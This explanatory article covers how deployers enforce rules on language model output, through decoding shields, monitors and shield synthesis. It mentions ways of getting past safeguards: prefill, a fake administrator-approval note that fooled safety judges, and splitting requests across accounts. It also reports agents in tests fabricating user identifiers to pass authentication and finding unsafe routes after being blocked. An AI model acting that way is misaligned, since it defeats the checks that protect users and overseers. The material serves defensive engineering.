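# Decoding-time shields and weight-level safety for language model outputs

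## How a language model writes text, and where a safety rule can act

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question and the conversation before it, the program produces a likely continuation, which the user reads as a reply. Companies build these models into search pages, customer-service desks and coding tools. Anyone who does this is called a deployer, and will have rules about what the model may write. For example, a pharmacy's assistant must not reveal another customer's prescriptions, and a public chatbot must not give instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen.

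The deployer can enforce such a rule through training or with a shield. Training can make the model unlikely to break the rule. This is called weight-level safety because the safe behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A shield is a mechanism outside the trained behaviour that blocks, reweights or replaces output while the model produces it, without changing the weights. Some deployers can use both and some only one, depending on which parts of the process they run.

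### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but can also be punctuation marks or spaces. A model's vocabulary is the list of all tokens available to it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, puts the typical vocabulary size in the tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the reply so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats.

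At each step, the model therefore chooses one token from a finite list. But Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only 20 tokens. Nobody can inspect them all in advance, so a rule about output has to work on the probabilities or on the text as it appears.

The scores, or logits, can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With zᵢ for the score of token i, the formula is

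pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is an adjustable setting, the temperature, and T = 1 leaves the scores as they are.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service system with four tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1, the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Because every token shares the same denominator, lowering one token's score raises the probabilities of the others.

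### Decoding and its settings

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy system would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the system would deny the request about twice in a hundred runs. An engineer can reproduce a draw exactly by fixing the random number generator, the weights and the computing conditions, but a customer of a managed service usually cannot, because the provider's hardware and software introduce small variations. A deployer who tries a dangerous prompt once and gets a safe reply could therefore get an unsafe one on another try.

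Temperature changes how strongly the draw favours the leading token. Hydari and Iqbal give these figures for the same four scores:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature makes the unlikely action rarer but still possible. At 0.5 the system would still deny the request roughly 800 times in a million draws. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that under temperature scaling every token keeps a probability above zero. Truncation removes the tail by setting some probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to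 at least p. With p = 0.9, the toy system at temperature 1 would keep three actions, because the first two reach only 0.839, and denial would become impossible. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) attributes the appeal of top-p to its flexibility. A fixed k can admit gibberish when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, and can cut off sensible options when many tokens are about equally likely.

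Neither setting is a safety measure. Truncation removes tokens because they are unlikely, regardless of their meaning, so a harmful continuation to which the model assigns high probability will survive any ordinary value of k or p. The settings do matter when stating how safe a model is. *BEAVER* (2025), which bounds the probability that a model's output meets a given rule, treats the decoding settings as part of the definition of that probability, so a bound computed at one temperature applies only to that temperature.

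The vocabulary also contains an end-of-text token, which the model assigns a probability at every step, as it does every other token. Generation stops when the decoder picks this token or, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, when the reply reaches a maximum length. In a sample response in *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the model continues "Hello!" with "How". The end-of-text token is the second most likely choice at that step, with a probability of about 1 in 57,000. A shield can end a reply early by forcing the decoder to pick this token.

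### Three places where a rule can act

Suppose the model has three possible first tokens for one prompt. Whichever it picks, the finished reply may or may not comply with the deployer's rule.

| First token | Probability of the token | Probability that the finished reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Well" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Sure" | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With no protection beyond what the model already has, the probability of a safe reply is

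0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.67,

so the unguarded model is safe 67% of the time. None of the three words is harmful. "Sure" is risky because of what tends to follow it, and some replies that open with it are fine. Greedy decoding would be a poor remedy here, since it would open every reply with "Sure".

Training changes the scores in the table. Developers adjust the weights, which determine the scores for every prefix, so that "Sorry" becomes more likely after a dangerous request or the text after "Sure" becomes less harmful. They train on examples of good replies or on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a higher probability that the model refuses unsafe requests. The protection is then part of the weights and needs no extra components at run time. However, it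 makes unsafe replies less likely without ruling them out, and Xu and colleagues add that it is expensive to revise and may lag behind new forms of attack.

A decoding shield leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes after the model computes probabilities but before a token is chosen. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes the decoder as using the model's scores to choose its own distribution, from which the next token comes. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which all the probability goes to one token. A shield also influences the decoder's distribution. It can set the probability of "Sure" to zero, reduce it, or substitute a fixed refusal. The base model is the model that supplies the scores, whether or not it has had safety training.

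*A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSafeGuard, a shield of this type built into beam search, a decoding method that extends several partial replies at once. A validator compares each candidate with examples that break the rule, such as toxic sentences, and rejects any candidate whose similarity to one of them reaches 0.3. The decoder replaces rejected candidates with the next most likely ones until enough pass. If every candidate fails, the system returns to the previous checkpoint and tries again. On a toxicity task, this lowered the average toxicity score by 29.7% compared with the best rival method. Checking at every step is slow, so LLMSafeGuard checks more often when the candidates resemble the forbidden examples and less often otherwise, which cut running time by at least 24%. The method works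 without retraining the model but requires control of the decoding loop.

A streaming check is also a shield, but it acts later and less precisely. It reads the reply as the model produces it and can stop or replace it, but it does not change the probabilities or the choice of any token. In the example, it would let "Sure" through and act only if the following text turned harmful. Anthropic runs such checks on its Claude models using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Since the Claude 4 models, a reply that the classifiers interrupt ends with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

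When a shield blocks the model's own choice, whatever it outputs or does instead is called the fallback. The simplest fallback is to stop. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes having another Claude model take over. If the reply is streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, and the words already sent stay on the user's screen. If the reply was to arrive in one piece, the interface drops the partial text and the second model starts again. A deployer who streams replies for speed therefore accepts that a user may read the start of a bad answer before the check acts.

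Many systems also filter prompts. Dong and colleagues treat input filters as a separate family of safeguards, which is sensible because these filters judge the request, and a request that looks harmless can still lead to output that breaks a rule. Filters can nevertheless reduce the number of requests reaching the model that are likely to cause a violation.

### Who controls each place

Control over training, token choice and the streaming check depends on how people reach the model.

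| | Training | Choice of token | Streaming check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Developer interface | Provider | Provider, apart from any settings it exposes | Provider, plus the developer for text the developer receives |
| Downloaded model | Publisher before release, then whoever holds the weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

A chat product uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, and users see only what the provider returns. Users influence the output through the words they type. This is enough for many jailbreaks (inputs or settings that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent), but it gives users no control over the decoder or the check that follows it.

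A developer interface sits in between, because the deployer is a customer building a product on a model that someone else hosts. Providers have traditionally given these customers some control over decoding. OpenAI lists a temperature between 0 and 2, a top-p setting, and a "logit bias" that raises or lowers a chosen token's score by up to 100 points. Subtracting 100 should in effect ban the token, which makes the logit bias a crude decoding shield. It applies to the entire reply, so a developer who used it to stop answers from opening with "Sure" would also block the word everywhere else. The same interface offers optional moderation of inputs and outputs, with one mode that blocks and another that only reports scores.

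Support for these settings varies by model, and it has shrunk on many recent ones. In 2025 Anthropic still let developers set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of at least 0.99 and no top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructed developers to omit all three settings. Both 5.2 models also reject prefill, a feature that let developers write the opening words of the model's reply. With prefill, a caller could supply "Sure" as the first word instead of having the model sample it.

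Other providers have also restricted these settings. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and that Google's later models will return an error if a request includes them. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. Providers may have several motives for this. One practical difficulty is that adjustable settings can interfere with watermarks, which are hidden marks of a text's origin. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark but may lack it when a request changes the sampling settings.

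A deployer who rents such a model cannot use a decoding shield unless the provider builds it. Xu and colleagues designed a system for this situation, in which the defender can neither change the weights nor use the decoder's scores. The system examines each prompt before it reaches the model, then either blocks it or attaches a written risk report for the model to take into account. The deployer can also check the reply on its way to the user, but finishing the check before the user sees anything adds some delay.

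An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change, reverses the situation. Its deployer can train it further, add any decoding shield and run any check on the output stream. After release, the publisher can do none of this to the copies other people run. The model comes with the publisher's safety training, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it. The publisher can also supply a shield, but this is separate software that users can leave switched off.

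## Writing a rule that can be enforced during generation

A shield has to apply its rule before the model has finished writing, and some rules do not allow this, however good the software. A shield can enforce "never print a card number" by blocking the last digit. Blocking does not work for "answer every legitimate question", because a half-written reply has not broken that rule yet. Computer scientists worked out how to distinguish these two kinds of rule for ordinary programs decades ago, and a deployer can use their results to check a rule before building anything.

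### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of claim about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The programs he studied ran several processes at once, and the steps of those processes could occur in too many orders to test them all.

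Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both ideas precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as a sequence of steps and a property as the set of runs it allows. For a language model, the run is the text and each token is a step. P denotes the set of allowed texts, σ a complete text, and σ[..i] its first i tokens.

Safety: if σ ∉ P, there is some i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β.

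Liveness: for every finite text α, there is some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

The card-number rule is a safety property because no later text can take the number back once its last digit has appeared. "Name a source" is a liveness property because any unfinished reply could still name one. "Safety" in this sense is unrelated to harm. For example, "use no capital letters" is a safety property, though breaking it hurts nobody. Breaking the rule "tell a suicidal user about a crisis line" could lead to a death, but that rule is a liveness property.

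Many rules forbid one thing and require another, such as "Check the customer's identity, and reveal no account details before that." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part excludes every text that reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The liveness part excludes texts that break the rule without reaching such a point, such as a conversation that goes on forever without an identity check. A deployer can use a shield to enforce the safety part and rely on training for the liveness part.

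### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. He derived the answer from the information available to such a monitor.

1. The monitor sees one run at a time. The rule must therefore apply to each run alone, without comparing it with others.
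2. The monitor does not know what comes next, and the program might stop at any moment. If the text so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program even if later text would have put things right. The rule must therefore be one under which a bad prefix stays bad: if τ breaks it, so does τσ for every continuation σ.
3. The monitor has to act at some definite step. Every text that breaks the rule must therefore already break it after finitely many steps.

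A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, and a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced this way either. Schneider's example is a limit on how long a user may wait for a resource. Halting the program can enforce a limit measured in program steps, but not one measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A deployer who promises a first word within two seconds has the same problem. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), add that software must be able to compute whether a finite text complies, and that empty output must comply too, since a monitor that halts at the first step produces no output.

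A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "answer the question" has no bad prefix, but 500 tokens without an answer is a bad prefix for "answer within 500 tokens". *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the procedures that AI agents (systems that act through software tools) follow, enforces rules with a bad prefix during the run and checks pure liveness rules only after the run ends. It treats a rule with a step limit as enforceable once the steps have run out. The deployer should still read such a rule closely, because a monitor can comply with the 500-token rule by halting every reply at token 499, even if the user has no answer.

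The monitor only has to track what matters to the rule. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and from then on halts any attempt to send.

Recent systems apply the same design to language models. *SpecGuard* (2026) compiles a rule about a whole dialogue into a finite-state monitor. A violation of any rule requires several observations, including something of substance in the model's replies, so a user's suspicious questions alone never count as one. *VIGIL* (2026) turns written requirements for agents into safety properties, for example that an agent must validate a JSON data file before passing it on.

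Halting monitors are easy to combine. Schneider points out that running several in series enforces all their rules, because text gets through only if every monitor accepts it. A pharmacy can write one short rule about card numbers and another about prescriptions, test each separately and run both. Schneider recommends collections of simple rules because people struggle to understand a single large one.

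A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, which helps when the weaker rule is hard to check. For example, blocking every run of sixteen digits stops sixteen-digit card numbers without having to distinguish them from other numbers. But it also blocks parcel numbers and order references of the same length, which adds to over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids all output enforces every other prohibition but makes the model unusable.

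### Monitors that edit the output

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the output as well as stop it. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes monitors that insert steps, monitors that suppress them, and edit automata, which do both. Ligatti and colleagues judge such monitors by soundness, which means the output always obeys the rule, and transparency, which means the monitor leaves compliant output unchanged or at least preserves its meaning.

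Insertion suits text well because most replies have a recognisable end. Suppose every answer about a medicine must include the pharmacist's phone number. A halting monitor cannot enforce this, because an unfinished answer has not yet broken the rule. An inserting monitor can wait until the model picks the end-of-text token, then check for the number and add it if it is missing. Bauer and colleagues use the same method in an example where every run ends with a special stop symbol, and the monitor makes its repairs when that symbol appears. If a reply could reach the maximum length first, the monitor has to reserve room for the number.

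A monitor can insert only what it can produce itself. Bauer and colleagues mention an exchange of signed documents, in which the monitor cannot supply a missing signature without the signer's private key. Similarly, a shield can add a phone number or a closing bracket, but it cannot supply an answer that the model failed to give.

An edit automaton can also hold steps back and release them later. Bauer and colleagues describe a market where customers who take apples must pay for them, and the monitor outputs the taking and the payment only once it has received both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique enforces a class they call renewal properties, provided that software can check whether each finite run complies and that empty output complies. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The class includes every safety property and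 some liveness properties. A shield that releases each paragraph only once it contains a citation would work this way.

This power depends on the monitor being able to delay steps. In their 2002 paper, the same three researchers required the monitor to pass on each compliant step as it arrived. Under that condition, editing could enforce only safety properties, unless the monitor also had information that some runs could not occur.

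Some steps must be allowed or blocked immediately, which limits the rules that can be enforced on them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment an agent makes. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide at once cannot, because it can't reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have come. Text likewise cannot be taken back once it has been streamed to a user's screen.

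Ray also proves that such a gate cannot enforce a wider class of rules by substituting one action for another. By the same reasoning, a decoding shield that swaps each forbidden token for a permitted one can still enforce only safety properties, although swapping may preserve more of the reply than halting would.

Editing monitors are harder to combine than halting ones. Bauer and colleagues warn that running two in series does not guarantee that both rules hold, because the later monitor may insert something the earlier one forbids. For example, one monitor might remove web links and the next might add a standard notice containing a link. The deployer can give the two monitors separate kinds of text to edit, or run the link check again at the end.

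### Shields that look ahead

Schneider's class excludes any mechanism with information about future steps or about other runs the program might produce. He left open how much such information would add. A language model provides such information because it gives next-token probabilities for any prefix. A shield can have the model continue a draft many times in private and count the continuations that break the rule, or it can use a predictor trained on earlier replies.

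In the earlier example with three possible opening words, only 40% of replies that open with "Sure" end up safe. A halting monitor has to let the word through, but a shield that knows the 40% figure can block it at once. "Sorry" and "Well" then have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of a safe reply rises from 0.67 to

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94.

The shield also replaces the 20% of original replies (0.5 × 0.4) that opened with "Sure" but were safe. These replacements are unnecessary, but a shield that acts on probabilities cannot avoid all of them.

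Looking ahead also helps when a violation can become unavoidable before it occurs. If a JSON reply must be complete within 500 tokens, a monitor that first acts at token 499 with twenty brackets open will probably fail, but one that counts open brackets can start closing them in time. In this case the shield can calculate exactly whether enough tokens remain. Shield synthesis extends the idea by computing in advance the positions from which every choice of tokens leads to a violation.

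### Rules about more than one reply

A breach of the rule "Reveal nothing about other users" may not be visible in any single reply. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant says "I can't discuss that person" about customers and "I have no record of that person" about everyone else. Each sentence is harmless alone, but together they let anyone find out who is a customer.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. Let T be the set of all texts a system can produce. The system satisfies an ordinary property P if every text in T belongs to P, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted sets of texts, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets does not change what other users observe. To test the pharmacy's assistant for something similar,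 the deployer could ask the same questions from one customer's account before and after changing another customer's record, then compare the replies. Because the model samples its text, the deployer has to compare the probabilities of replies, not just one pair of replies.

Blocking text can break a hyperproperty that held before. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If some of those choices are removed so that the system always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret. A shield that intervenes only when a reply mentions a real customer has a similar flaw, because the intervention confirms that the customer exists. The usual remedy is a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Here the deployer can use ordinary access control to keep other customers' records out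 of the prompt.

A limit on a rate also applies to many replies together. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a limit on the average response time within each run, an ordinary property, from a limit on the average over all runs, a hyperproperty. "Fewer than one reply in 1,000 may contain an insult" is a hyperproperty of this kind, because no single reply can violate it. A monitor can instead track the rate in one continuous log, but its rule language must support arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that a common logic for rules about past events cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window.

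A deployer can enforce the rule "give no harmful help over many conversations" only across conversations it can link. If one log holds all of a user's conversations, the deployer can treat them as a single long run, and the bad prefix ends with the reply that supplies the last missing piece. If the user spreads the questions over several accounts, no single account contains that prefix, so a monitor that checks each account separately can't detect it.

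The following table classifies these rules.

| Rule | Kind | What a shield can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never print a card number | Safety | Block the token that would complete the number |
| Give valid JSON | Safety and liveness | Block tokens that make valid JSON impossible, and close the brackets in time |
| Answer every legitimate question | Liveness | Nothing by blocking, since the answer has to come from the model |
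| Answer within 500 tokens | Safety, because of the deadline | Recognise the breach at token 500, or act earlier to prevent it |
| Include a phone number in medical answers | Liveness until the reply ends | Insert the number before the end |
| Reveal nothing about other users | Hyperproperty | Enforce a stricter rule about access to records |
| Give no harmful help over many conversations | Safety, if one log covers them all | Block the reply that completes the harmful set |
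| Insult users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies | Hyperproperty | Reduce the risk in each reply, while the deployer measures the rate |

### When the rule has no definition

Several of these rules contain a word with no formal definition, such as "harmful", "legitimate" or "insult". Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope to prove their own definitions right, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. A deployer has the same difficulty with "harmful", which does not define a set of texts until somebody decides what it covers.

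Even an exact definition may not allow a perfect shield. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a shield can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule that forbids messages by their effect on an idealised reader who carries out any program a message describes, because no algorithm can predict in general what a program will do.

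This matters less in practice because real models stop at a maximum length. The number of forbidden texts is therefore finite, and a perfect shield exists in principle, although no general method constructs one for every length. The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a shield errs in ordinary use. The more immediate problem for deployers is that nobody can write down the full set of harmful texts.

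The deployer therefore writes a checkable proxy or a natural-language policy. A proxy replaces the vague word with something a program can test, such as a list of phrases or a pattern of digits. A policy describes what the model must not write, and a trained judge, such as a classifier trained on that policy, scores each reply. One rule can use both. Ray's example forbids an assistant from emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the email contains personal information.

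A proxy fails when its test does not match the deployer's intention. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message. A pattern that matches sixteen digits misses a card number written out in words. Adding a pattern for each missed case can make the rules unwieldy. *GAVEL* (2026), which builds rules from small elements that it detects in a model's internal activity, warns of this problem when the elements are very narrow, such as one for each variant of hate speech.

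The model may also find a way around the proxy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, describes one set of tests in which checking each action did not make the whole task safe. Agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a shield had blocked the direct one.

False alarms from a proxy are easy to notice because they appear in the shield's log and in users' complaints. Misses are harder to find, since a reply that passes the test triggers nothing. Schneider suggests running the formal rule on concrete scenarios and comparing the results with the informal requirement. For card numbers, the scenarios should include numbers in words, numbers with unusual spacing and a parcel number that should pass. After launch, people also need to read a random sample of the replies the shield let through.

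A judge can recognise a paraphrase that no pattern covers, but it also misses some violations and flags some acceptable text. The deployer has to choose a threshold that trades one kind of error against the other. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. The chance that a judge scored a random malicious instruction above a random ordinary one ranged from 66% to 86% across the judges. He then set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that aims to keep misses below a target.

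With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything. This was largely because each calibration used only about 17 malicious instructions, too few to certify a miss rate below roughly 1 in 18. With a target of 10%, a judge built on Google's Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. These figures come from bare instructions without context, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would do on full conversations. They do show that a deployer needs many labelled violations before promising a low miss rate.

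Judges are also open to manipulation. Ray added a 16-token note to the text the judge read, saying that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A deployer can look for this weakness by rewriting known violations in many ways and scoring them again. If two careful readers of the policy disagree about the same reply, the deployer has to rewrite the policy, because retraining the judge will not remove the ambiguity.

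Tests on recorded text miss another kind of failure, because blocking an action changes what the model does next. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a judge that could block its actions. An attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 cases and only with it in 5. The deployer can find such cases only by running the whole system with the shield on.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and name who reviews the mistakes. The rule needs a separate error rate for the adversary because a low average error rate on ordinary traffic does not limit the damage an attacker can do. If a fraction α of uses comes from attackers, who get a forbidden output past the shield with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least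 ασλ. For example, if attackers account for one use in 1,000, succeed half the time and cause at least $10,000 of damage with each success, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the shield never makes a mistake with anyone else.

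## Building a shield with a proven guarantee

When a rule has an exact definition, a deployer can prove that the shielded output never breaks it. The method comes from chip design, where engineers often depend on circuits that are too complex to verify, or that come from another company and can't be inspected. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed leaving such a circuit unchanged and attaching a small component, the shield, that corrects its output. Engineers then only have to verify the shield.

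Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but only a few rules are critical. The two roads must never both have a green light, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also be red for a moment before the green light switches from one road to the other.

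A shield that always showed red would obey all of these rules, but no traffic would ever move. Bloem and colleagues therefore require both correctness, which means that the combined output always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, which means that the shield changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible. The shield also has to act immediately. Unlike some monitors for ordinary programs, it cannot halt or delay output, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment.

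Bloem and colleagues compute the shield from the rules alone, so it works with any controller. A shield for text can also work with any base model, but a model with a different vocabulary needs a new table of permitted tokens.

### Computing which states are safe

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To keep the agent safe, the shield has to look beyond the next step and know which situations make a violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

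Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute this.

1. Model the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and then an imagined opponent, the environment, picks one of the outcomes that the model permits.
2. Mark the unsafe states, such as a collision.
3. Work backwards. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can force it into a state that already has a mark. Repeat until a round adds no new states, which is called a fixed point.
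4. The unmarked states form the winning region. Allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

With U for the set of unsafe states and Dᵢ for the states marked after i rounds, step 3 is

D₀ = U

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, some outcome of a in s lies in Dᵢ}.

This is a safety game, which the agent wins by staying out of U forever. Every state in the winning region has at least one action that is sure to keep the agent inside, because otherwise step 3 would have marked that state. The region contains no unsafe states, so an agent that starts inside and takes only actions that keep it there never reaches one. If step 3 marks the starting state, no shield can give the guarantee, and the deployer learns before launch that the rule is too strict.

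Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone on a grid as their example. A south-west wind can turn a flight north or east into a flight north-east. The first round of the computation marks one cell beside a building as dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The next rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then three. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves.

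Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither fill up completely nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres in that time and fill the tank, so the shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open below 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. The game has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second. The model leaves out the tank's heater, whose energy use the agent had to learn to minimise.

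The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres. Another 9 litres could then flow in before the valve was allowed to close, and the tank would overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game, which counts as won as soon as the world does something the model rules out, and the guarantee no longer applies from that point.

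Minimum interference also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, there is some world, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The action might still have been harmless in the real world. A more cautious model is more likely to cover what actually happens, but it also causes more unnecessary interventions.

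The method can also handle rules about numbers. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give a two-part rule: after an input below 10, the next output must exceed 9, and when an input is 10 or more, the output must not exceed that input. For the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, a system proposes the outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The shield changes only the last output, from 11 to 10, the only whole number that satisfies both parts. The paper also compares two shield designs. One built from a single correct strategy sometimes overrides harmless outputs because they differ from what that strategy would have produced, while one built from the whole winning region avoids these corrections.

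### Acting before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues note that post-shields are easier to add to an existing system, while pre-shields leave the final decision with the agent.

The choice of replacement affects how well the agent performs. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield took the first safe one. In a test with a moving obstacle, a robot found the best path only when it could submit three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. A language model produces such a ranking at every step because it assigns a probability to every token.

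If the traffic controller shows two green lights and the shield corrects this, the controller continues as if its output had not been changed, and the shield cannot immediately determine which legal output the controller should have given. Bloem and colleagues' shield tracks all the possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity. After a violation, it may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If a second violation occurs in that time, it enforces only the rules and no longer keeps its changes small. Text generation avoids this difficulty because the decoder appends the shield's token to the prefix, so the model continues from the corrected text.

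### Allowing a small risk

An absolute guarantee is sometimes impossible. If the model allows a sensor to fail at any time, the imagined opponent will make it fail at the worst moment, and there may be no winning region. A probabilistic shield instead uses the probability of each outcome and has two settings, a risk threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. The horizon is needed because an event with a tiny fixed chance at each step will almost certainly happen eventually.

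Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, if the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all other states when h = 0. Otherwise,

x(s, h) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows an action if the risk that remains after taking it, calculated in this way, is at most ε.

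This definition assumes safe behaviour from the next step on, which the shield does not enforce. Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The rule limits the total risk to 0.1. At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. It allows B at the second step for the same reason, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that always chooses B meets disaster with probability

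1 − 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the limit, although every step passed the test.

A shield could instead track the risks already taken and allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues point out that such shields tend to be hard to compute, and that they tend to be overcautious because they restrict the agent for dangers it has already survived. Forbidding B altogether works in this example, but in other models a similar ban can leave the agent with no allowed action.

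The same arithmetic applies to any text shield that limits risk token by token, including one that uses a learned value function. If each of 500 tokens carries a 0.1% risk, the risk for the whole reply is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A deployer therefore has to set a limit for the whole reply and derive the per-token limit from it.

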